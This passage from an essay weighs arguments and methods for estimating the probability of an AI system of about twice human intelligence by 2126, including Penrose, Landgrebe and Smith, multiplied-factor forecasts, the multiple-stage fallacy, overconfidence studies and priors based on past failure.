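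*Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) gives a short version of Penrose's argument, and warns that his own is more careful. Suppose that a machine T prints exactly the statements a certain mathematician would assert. From T's program we can construct a statement G that amounts to "T will never print G". If T printed G, G would be false. The mathematician is sure of never asserting a falsehood, so T can't print one either. T therefore never prints G, and G is true. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and assert G, which contradicts the assumption that T prints everything the mathematician would assert.

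*On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms* explains that current theories of physics are computable and seem to underlie all of chemistry and biology. An impractically large program could therefore simulate a mathematician, which contradicts the first half of Penrose's argument. Penrose concludes that physics must contain laws that no computer can simulate. According to *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, he expects to find them where classical and quantum physics meet.

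The usual reply is that mathematicians do make mistakes. Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, and *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) credits Alan Turing with suggesting that the obvious way around it is to give up consistency. Penrose concluded in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), that mathematicians do not rely on anything "knowably sound". A brain could satisfy that condition by running a program that is slightly unreliable, or one that is reliable although nobody can know it. Gödel himself allowed for the second possibility. In *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) he describes a mind that is equivalent to a finite machine but cannot completely understand its own functioning. Among the technical objections, *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?* identifies a line in Penrose's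 proof that goes far beyond what Gödel proved.

Even if Penrose is right, his argument gives only limited support to the claim that such a system is unlikely. A system could do a scientist's work at twice the speed without being able to assert its own version of G. And if brains use non-computable physics, engineers might learn to build systems that use it too.

### Landgrebe and Smith on systems that nobody can model

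Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue, without appealing to new physics, that computers can't reproduce the mind because nobody can write down an adequate model for them to run. They accept that the mind is entirely material. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that no mathematical model captures how people behave in dialogue, so no program can, and that a system that can't is not generally intelligent. People now have long conversations with language models every day, so this argument works only with a very strict standard for dialogue. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they allow that a program can partly emulate a mind, as a weather forecast partly emulates the weather.

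The latest version of Landgrebe and Smith's argument, in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), depends on a property called ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will win about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After two rounds, on average, three players in four have less than they started with, and the crowd's gain comes from the fourth, who won both rounds.

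Machine learning tunes a system to make few errors on a sample of past data. Statistical theory guarantees that it will keep making few errors only if future data come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems that never settle into a fixed distribution, so the guarantee never applies to the behaviour that matters most, coping with new situations.

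Their opponents answer, as Chalmers does, that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle extends this claim to every finite physical system, but Landgrebe and Smith point out that it is a conjecture, not a theorem. They deny that anyone could obtain the equations and exact starting state for a brain's roughly 10^26 interacting particles, though they don't deny that a computer could work out the brain's behaviour from them. That is a good objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but people who hope to emulate brains plan to work with cells and connections, and nobody has shown that this level is too coarse.

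A more serious problem is that the absence of a guarantee doesn't mean the system will fail. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. So at least one kind of physical system copes with an unpredictable world without a complete model of it. A machine would only have to cope about as well as people do. It would not have to predict the world or reproduce one person's life moment by moment. Similarly, a simulated storm can behave like a storm without matching any real storm.

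Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. Top systems scored close to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after an audit of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also recite reference solutions from memory. Memorised answers make scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't show that an ability is missing.

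They do make one testable prediction, that machines will fail on material absent from their training data. This already looks wrong as a general claim, because AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. A narrower claim, that machines will fail in open-ended situations such as running a business through a crisis, is harder to test.

Doubts of this kind lower an estimate in proportion to how convincing they are. Someone who would otherwise give human-level AI an 80% chance by 2126, but thinks there is a 30% chance that Landgrebe and Smith are right, should lower that estimate to 56% (0.8 × 0.7). Only someone who is almost certain that Landgrebe and Smith are right can get a very low figure from their argument alone.

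### Ten steps to 0.4%

The other argument for a low probability does not require such certainty. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less by 2043. They entered the paper in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Both worked on AI, Ari Allyn-Feuer at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They named ten events that all had to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

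| Event, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% | 0.74% |
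| Delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five events lower the estimate most, with a combined probability of about 1%. The probability of avoiding all five possible derailments is 38%. The cost of running the system has a larger effect than any other item on the list. If it were certain to fall far enough, the final estimate would be 2.5%.

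The authors explained several of the factors in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. The 60% is the chance of algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. The 40% reflects how long the learning might take. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight, but a self-driving car has to learn partly on real roads, where feedback is slow and expensive. If the algorithms arrived only in 2038, little time would be left before 2043 to train them on all those tasks. The 16% comes from an estimate that computing has to become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient.

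This estimate applies only loosely to a twice-human system. The paper's target has to be cheap and able to do physical work, so a single very expensive computer that thought far better than any person would count as a doubling by the quality measure but fail the paper's test. But a doubling by the output measure is harder to achieve than the paper's target, because the system has to do the work of two experts for the price of one.

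The short deadline is also a large part of why the estimate is so low. In forum comments, Sanders reports that the paper's figure for 2100 is 41% and guesses about 3% for 2053. Ten equal factors would each have to be about 58% to multiply to 0.4%, and about 91% to multiply to 41%. Sanders says that even ten more years would be a huge advantage, because people could use the time to build chip factories, make algorithms more efficient, collect training data and recover from setbacks.

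More time therefore makes all of the first five factors easier to satisfy. It also changes what counts as a derailment. The paper counts a war as one only if it delays success beyond 2043, so a fifteen-year delay could easily make a twenty-year forecast fail but might hardly affect one that runs to 2126. A longer period contains more wars, but they would make the forecast fail only if they stopped the work permanently or set it back by several decades.

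None of the ten factors can be settled before the 2043 deadline, but some of the reasoning behind them now looks dated. In 2023 Sanders thought it was clear that nobody had the algorithms. Today even Landgrebe and Smith call language models "very effective and efficient" at software engineering if people review the output carefully, and a 60% chance of having the algorithms by 2043 looks low. Sanders's example of slow learning was the self-driving car. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, although they needed far more practice than a teenager does. Language models also do many kinds of written work for much less than $25 an hour. The paper's cost factor covers nearly all tasks, including the hardest, so this doesn't prove the 16% estimate wrong, but it makes it harder to defend.

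Even the 41% estimate for 2100 is about half the 80% from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, though this is partly because the panel leaves out physical work.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, thinks people should not make estimates like this at all. He calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits it by listing stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number that mostly reflects the method.

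Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains, Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each (0.5^6 is 1.6%). By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 75%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure in 2015 may have been reasonable, but he objects to the 25%.

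The most important of his three criticisms is that people use absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones. Suppose the beans in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance that the first bean drawn is blue is 1/3. Multiplying 1/3 by itself for 100 draws gives a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10^47 that all 100 are blue. But if the first bean is blue, the rest are too, so the other 99 factors are all 1 and the correct probability is 1/3.

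Technology is less tidy than a jar of beans, but early successes are still evidence that later steps will succeed. If someone has invented algorithms that can learn nearly any job, investors will probably pay for a lot of chips. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should take earlier successes into account don't adjust enough, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds much less than watching him do it.

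His next criticism is that people avoid probabilities close to 100%. This does little harm in a short chain and a great deal in a long one:

| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 82% |

Raising the probability of each of ten steps from 80% to 95% raises the overall probability from about 11% to about 60%. Few people could say which figure is right for a step such as the growth of the chip industry. If an event really has a 90% chance and we split it into ten equally likely steps, each must get about 99%. Anyone who has read about overconfidence will hesitate to write down 99% ten times. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more steps.

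The remaining criticism is that people treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it. If a chain has five steps with a 50% chance each, the chance of completing all five is 3%. If every failed step also has a 50% chance of a workaround, the chance of getting past each step rises to 75%, and the chance of getting past all five rises to 24%. Trump's nomination was a simple example. He won enough delegates before the convention, so the sixth stage, a fight at the convention, never took place.

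One critic in the forum discussion made a similar objection to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. If five quantities are each equally likely to be above or below average, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32. But if they vary symmetrically, the chance that their total is above average is 1 in 2, because high values make up for low ones. In the same way, very efficient algorithms would make up for a shortage of chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, and that their unconditional probabilities were far lower for some events. This is a good answer to the charge about conditioning, but it doesn't fully answer the critic, because multiplying by the probability of an event that isn't needed makes the estimate too low, even if that probability is conditional.

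### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death, a practice called cryonics, would be revived. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each probability in the estimate already assumed nothing earlier had gone wrong. He had left out alternative routes because he knew of no good ones, and he gave the most likely, reviving the frozen body itself, less than a 0.1% chance. He did not accept that he was a motivated sceptic, because he had set a threshold in advance and would have signed up for cryonics if his estimate had passed it.

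Kaufman did accept that middling probabilities had been a problem. In his first version, the "other" ways to fail added up to 75%, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example of how much this could matter. Kaufman's numbers gave about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make nearly all the later ways to fail less likely too.

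Kaufman's best point is that Yudkowsky had only two examples, one of which nobody can check yet. He also offers a case where multiplying works well. Companies predict what share of people will complete a process much better by estimating the share who get through each step than by guessing the total. Another commenter, who had taken part in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters broke questions down "all the time". That is one person's memory, but it counts against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way. The comparison with companies is weaker, because they can count how many people pass each step, and nobody has similar data on how often civilisations manage to build cheap robots.

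There is also a mathematical defence. The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it can't be wrong. Nielsen relied on this in a long exchange with an anonymous reader under his essay. The reader suggested an extra step between B, rapid self-improvement, and C, the transformation of the world. The machines would also have to care about the physical world instead of disappearing into virtual ones. Call this step B′. Nielsen replied that if C can't happen without B′, then

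P(C|B) = P(C|B′) × P(B′|B)

and the extra step changes nothing. The probability of C given B already includes the chance that the machines lose interest.

The reader agreed with the equation but not with how Nielsen chose his ranges. Nielsen had allowed 0.2 to 0.9 for C given B. If each half of the divided step gets the same range because reasonable people could doubt it, the product runs from 0.04 to 0.81. The lower bound falls by a factor of five although nobody has learned anything new. To keep the original range, each half would need to run from about 0.45 to 0.95, the square roots of 0.2 and 0.9.

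Nielsen answered that we notice such mistakes when we look at what the numbers imply. Suppose a sceptic adds four steps after the construction of human-level computers, such as somebody allowing them to run freely, and gives each a 50% chance. The sceptic is then claiming that if people build these machines, there is a 15 in 16 chance that they will keep them locked up or otherwise not use them. Hardly any important technology has stayed locked up for long, so the 50% figures must be too low.

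The reader then listed a chain of eight steps, and Nielsen objected that part of it implied a 99% chance that a working design would never be used. The reader replied that this was exactly the complaint about Nielsen's own essay. Nielsen was right that splitting a step doesn't change its true probability, but the reader was right that it usually changes people's guesses. Another reader concluded that asking people directly for the final probability would be better. But a direct guess has no parts that anyone can check, and this exchange was useful because Nielsen and the reader could see each other's numbers.

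People who expect success can make the opposite mistake by listing too many alternative routes. Suppose someone names ten routes to a twice-human system, gives each a 20% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If the right figure for each is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 40%, and any obstacle the routes share would lower it further. This mistake is easier to miss because people seldom write the numbers down and instead just say there are many ways to succeed.

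### How to test a chain

A good way to test a chain of steps is to try to describe, for each step, a future in which the outcome happens without it. For example, doubling by the quality measure requires only one system, at any price. That system doesn't need robots, a running cost below $25 an hour, or, probably, massive growth in chip production. Without those three factors, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's product rises from 0.4% to 9%. This is only a rough figure for human-level AI by 2043, because they chose the other factors with these three in place, and doubling that AI's quality would be a further step. But the 0.4% is so low mostly because of requirements that this question doesn't have.

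For each remaining step, it helps to write down what else would be true if all the earlier steps had happened, such as who would be investing, what computers would cost, and what the machines would be able to do. If the step's probability stays the same after this exercise, there should be a reason why the earlier successes don't affect it.

Finally, we can merge neighbouring steps and ask whether we would defend the combined figure. The second to fifth factors in the paper multiply to 1.8%. Anyone who uses them must believe that even if somebody invents the right algorithms by 2043, there is about a 98% chance that slow learning, cost, robots or chips will keep cheap, general AI out of reach past 2043. This is easy to believe if the algorithms arrive in 2042, but much harder if they arrive in 2030. Anyone who applied the same factors to 2126 would have to believe that the algorithms could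 exist for most of a century without anyone making them cheap and useful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't believe that, which is why their own figure for 2100 is about a hundred times higher.

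## Whether anyone can justify a figure near zero

People have defended figures far lower than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4%. In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a research group in the effective altruism movement, published an online calculator for working out how much to worry about AI. Users chose the probability that dangerous superintelligent systems would exist within a century from a menu running from 90% down to 0.01%. Several people complained that they wanted to answer one in a million or one in a billion, and one of them thought that even human-level AI this century had a chance of about one in a million.

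The blogger Scott Alexander replied in an essay on overconfidence that hardly anyone could know enough about the next hundred years of technology to be that sure superintelligence wouldn't arrive. He was not arguing that it was likely.

### How often people are wrong when they feel certain

Alexander's evidence includes experiments that the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1977. In these experiments, which Plous describes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people answered hundreds of general knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability that each answer was right. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time.

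The psychologists wondered whether people had misunderstood probabilities, so they ran a second experiment with odds. People saw pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, picked the one that killed more Americans, and gave the odds that they were right. Up to about 3 to 1, their odds matched their accuracy fairly well. But when they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were wrong 27% of the time instead of 1%. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were still wrong 10% to 15% of the time. Alexander puts the error rate for the one-in-a-million answers at 5%, which is still 50,000 times the rate those odds imply.

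People remained overconfident even after a twenty-minute lecture on odds. They still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 when 5 to 1 would have been right. In another version, the experimenters offered bets based on the stated odds. Thirteen of 19 people accepted, although they were wrong on 12% of the answers to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or better.

These were quick answers to quiz questions, and some people do much better in their own fields. Plous reports that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and American weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. They all regularly find out whether they were right, which people forecasting the year 2126 can't do.

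### When one in a million is a sound figure

Alexander also suggested a test. Anyone who claims a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong should expect to be wrong about once in a million similar statements. Here, those statements would be predictions about a century of science and technology, such as "nobody will find a simple engineering fix for global warming". At 25 to a page, a million of them would fill about 27 books as long as *War and Peace*.

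Experts have made far fewer than a million predictions that a technology would not arrive soon, and some of them were badly wrong. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction might release it. These examples are a biased sample, because people rarely retell correct forecasts of failure. Still, if experts were wrong only once in a million such predictions, there would be almost no examples like these.

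Lotteries are different because we know how the draw works and can count the possible results. If a lottery has 100 million tickets and one winner, we can predict that each of a million named ticket holders will lose, and have a 99% chance of making no mistakes.

A long record can also support a tiny figure. Alexander's example is the chance that someone will disprove Pythagoras's theorem next year. If mathematicians have checked 5,000 great theorems about as thoroughly as Pythagoras's, and have known them for 200 years on average, that makes a million theorem-years without a disproof. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that asteroids allow a mixture of both methods. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency depends on size, so they can estimate how often a huge one should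 happen.

Forecasters who put the chance of a twice-human system by 2126 near zero can't calculate that figure as they would the odds of a lottery, because they can't list the possible centuries and count the ones in which someone builds such a system. They also have no record of similar centuries to consult. NASA similarly had no such count or record to support its official estimate that one space shuttle launch in 100,000 would end in catastrophe. *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th mission, and NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time it retired them.

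A forecaster can also overlook a whole route. If there is some path to an event, then

P(event) ≥ P(path) × P(event | path)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering produces people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, and a 1% chance that they then invent human-level AI within the century. The probability of human-level AI is then at least one in 10,000, even if every other approach is hopeless. Alexander's other example is the theory that most of the difficulty is in building something as capable as a rat's brain, and that the rest is mainly making it bigger. If this theory has a 10% chance of being right, and researchers have a 10% chance of reaching the rat's level, the probability is at least 1%.

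Alexander made these inputs up, and a sceptic can reject them. But someone who puts the probability at one in a million and accepts a 1% chance of the genetic engineering has to believe that the resulting geniuses would have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of success. Most people who give such figures have probably never considered this.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A sceptic might have a model that really does produce a figure of one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why the sceptic still shouldn't believe the figure. They were writing about official reports on whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth, but their formula applies to any argument. Let X be the event, A the claim that the argument is sound, and ¬A the claim that it isn't. Then

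P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

The argument itself supplies only P(X|A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a million, that the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that the event would then have a 10% chance. The result is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Almost all of it comes from the chance of model error, and it would be about one in a thousand even if the model had given exactly zero. The same correction hardly affects a middling figure. If the model had said 20%, the result would be 19.9%.

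Is a 1% chance of error too harsh? Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The rate of serious flaws must be higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide errors into three kinds:

- Calculation: NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.
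- Model: the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out what one kind of lithium would do.
- Theory: Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

All three involved physics or engineering, where theories are much better tested than any theory of what people will be able to build in 2126, so 1% is a low estimate of the chance that the sceptic's argument is wrong.

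The probability of the event if the argument fails is harder to estimate. For human-level AI, it ought to be the probability the sceptic would have given without the argument, and Nielsen's lower bound of 10% seems a reasonable minimum. At 10%, anyone who puts the overall probability at one in a million must be at least 99.999% sure that the argument is sound.

Doubt about a model that gives a figure of one in a million should raise the estimate, because the true probability can't be much lower but could be much higher. For the same reason, doubt should lower a forecast of 99.9999%. Doubt shouldn't always raise a middling estimate, since the model could be wrong in either direction.

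Sceptics can reduce the problem by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. The overall probability then falls to about one in 100,000. Penrose's argument and that of Landgrebe and Smith might make such a pair, since only Penrose's needs new physics. But given the replies to them, neither argument deserves close to the 99% confidence this calculation requires.

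### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the principle that nobody should assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except a contradiction or a logical truth. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

The rule exists because no evidence can change a probability of zero. Given new evidence, people should multiply their odds by how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so a person who started there would have to keep denying that twice-human systems exist even after working with one. For someone who started at one in a million, evidence that is 1,000 times likelier if the claim is true would raise the probability to about one in 1,000, and a second, independent piece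 of equally strong evidence would raise it to 50%.

Cromwell's rule excludes only zero itself, so it can't tell us whether one in a million is too low.

### What 70 years of failure imply

One way to get a number is to consider only how long people have tried and failed to build human-level AI. AI became a research field at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years later, nobody has built a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks.

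The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this. It starts by treating every possible yearly success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is m/(n + m + 1). After 70 years of failure, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 years is therefore 100/171, or 58%.

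This reply to people who say one in a million is weaker than it looks, because the rule has an absurd starting point. It implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding within a year. If we count months instead of years, that chance rises to 12/13, or 92%.

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson kept the method but changed the starting point. He looked at how often people have achieved other ambitious research goals and judged that a reasonable first-year chance was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 300 as his central choice. He called this a "semi-informative" prior, a prior being a probability held before seeing the evidence. If the first-year chance is 1/N and *n* years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next *m* years is m/(N + n + m − 1).

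| Chance of success in the first year | Chance next year, after 70 failures | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 37% |
| 1 in 300 (Davidson's central choice) | 1 in 370 | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

Laplace's rule and Davidson's central choice give such different answers because Davidson starts with a much lower yearly chance of success. Under Laplace's rule, the yearly chance after 70 failures depends almost entirely on those failures and very little on the starting assumption. Davidson's starting chance is already only 1 in 300, and the same 70 failures lower it only to 1 in 370.

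Both calculations assume that human-level AI can be built. Suppose someone in 1956 had thought there was a 50% chance that it couldn't. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, researchers had an 81% chance of failing for 70 years even if the goal was possible, so their failure is only weak evidence that it's impossible. The figure for the next century falls from 21% to about 10%. Under Laplace's rule, they had only a 1 in 71 chance of failing for that long if the goal was possible. Their failure is then strong evidence that it's impossible, and the figure falls from 58% to 0.8%.

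All these figures are for human-level AI, so a system of twice human intelligence would be less likely. If a human-level system has a 25% chance of leading to one that meets the quality measure, as in the earlier invented example, Davidson's 21% becomes about 5%. But the method leaves out everything that researchers have achieved since 1956. Davidson got higher figures when he measured effort by the growth of research and computing power rather than by calendar years.

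The last row of the table shows that, to reach one in a million by this method, critics of the calculator would need to believe that the chance in 1956 was 1 in 100 million a year. They have no reason to choose such a number if they know only that the problem is hard and that people have failed so far.

### Teapots and coins

In 1952 Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to find. Nobody could disprove the claim, but that is no reason to take it seriously. A sceptic might say the same about the claim that a system of about twice human intelligence will be built within a century.

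But we doubt the teapot is there because we know where teapots are made and what it would take to launch one, and we know of nobody who has tried. If a rocket company announced plans to launch one, the probability would jump. SpaceX did put a car into orbit around the Sun in 2018. By contrast, large companies are already trying to build a twice-human system, and human brains show that at least the human level is possible.

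Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post by Thorstad, makes a more careful version of the objection. Thorstad criticises people who defend a bold claim by saying that it must deserve at least a 1% chance, without offering new evidence. He points out that anyone can invent bold claims, and gives the example of a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, to which he would assign a probability below 10^−100. Most such claims must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude each other. If no two of a million stories about the future can both be true, their average probability is at most one in a million.

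This is a good argument against believing any detailed story. Thorstad's main target is one such story, the theory that the risk of human extinction is high now, will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. The claim that someone will build a twice-human system by 2126 is much broader, and a huge number of different stories would make it true. His criticism does apply to Alexander's neglected paths, where the 1% figures have little evidence behind them. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied under the post that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so a sceptic can't just declare a low starting point to be the default, and both sides have to give reasons.

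From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* uses mathematics to defend figures near zero. In large systems, probabilities often move towards 0 or 1. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. So if building a system of twice human intelligence requires enough separate things to go right, a minimum estimate of 1% would be far too high.

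As with Yudkowsky's jar of beans, the tiny probability depends on treating the tosses as independent. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that somebody has supplied two-headed coins, the chance of all heads never falls below one in 1,000, however many coins we toss. The blog's author replies that mathematical patterns and economic history are evidence, which critics must answer with evidence of their own. Past industrial revolutions, for example, all ran into diminishing returns. That history is a reason to lower an estimate, but a handful of industrial revolutions is far too few to support an estimate of one in a million. And if large systems do tend towards 0 or 1, someone who doesn't know which side of the threshold we are on should still give a middling probability.

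### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, at least as a basis for government policy. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a reliable theory, or having a good record of personal judgement. Human extinction has no precedent and no reliable theory to predict it, and personal judgements of its probability vary enormously. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

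Track records can't show who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both always know the true probability, but one never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead, we would have to score around 100 million forecasts with one standard scoring method, or a trillion with another. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only about one question in a hundred, and then by very little. Actual records are tiny. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports known outcomes for just 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of them short-term.

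They also suspect that published figures are too high. One common scoring method gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number at the high end. Cromwell's rule, the advice against assigning 0% or 100% to anything that logic alone doesn't settle, could have the same effect on a nervous forecaster.

The way an interviewer asks for a probability can affect the answer more than the forecaster's opinions do. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the institute's report on the tournament, describes a survey of 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then gave the same group examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".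 The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

The format and the examples changed at the same time. Format has some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20", so they may need a larger percentage to express the same level of worry. But the examples probably explain most of the difference. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up in which his team removed the lowest examples and several people picked the lowest number that was left.

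Examples can also help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to one in 70,000, and Karger said the answer was around one in 50,000. At the time, nobody had tried the new format on experts or on superforecasters, who are more used to working with probabilities.

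The survey suggests that the people who complained about the calculator were partly right. Someone who means "almost certainly not" will tend to pick the lowest option, so if the menu stops at 0.01%, that person will appear to believe the chance is one in 10,000. But the survey also suggests that "one in a million" often just expresses an attitude. Some of the people who chose it would probably have chosen one in a billion if the menu had gone that low.

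The objection that forecasts are unreliable is weaker for building a twice-human system than for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI milestones are more feasible to forecast, provided they are clearly defined. A doubling in output or task length could be such a milestone, although nobody alive today is likely to check a forecast with a deadline of 2126. People who give very low figures for extinction may still expect the technology to arrive. When the institute brought together 22 people with opposite views of the danger, the sceptics put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%, but gave a 90% chance that by then AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields. The worried group put the chance of AI outperforming people to that extent at 88%.

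Unreliable forecasts don't favour a figure near zero either. If nobody can use track records to tell 1% from one in a million, nobody can use them to defend one in a million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment, adds that decision-makers often have to rely on rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise choosing policies that would be worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities, which a government can do without deciding whether the right figure is 1% or 30%.

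### A 1% chance is not a Pascal's mugging

Some people suspect that any argument from a low probability is a trick. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. You think this is almost certainly false, so the stranger keeps raising the offer until the reward multiplied by its tiny probability is worth more than the wallet. The trick works only if your probability shrinks more slowly than the promised reward grows.

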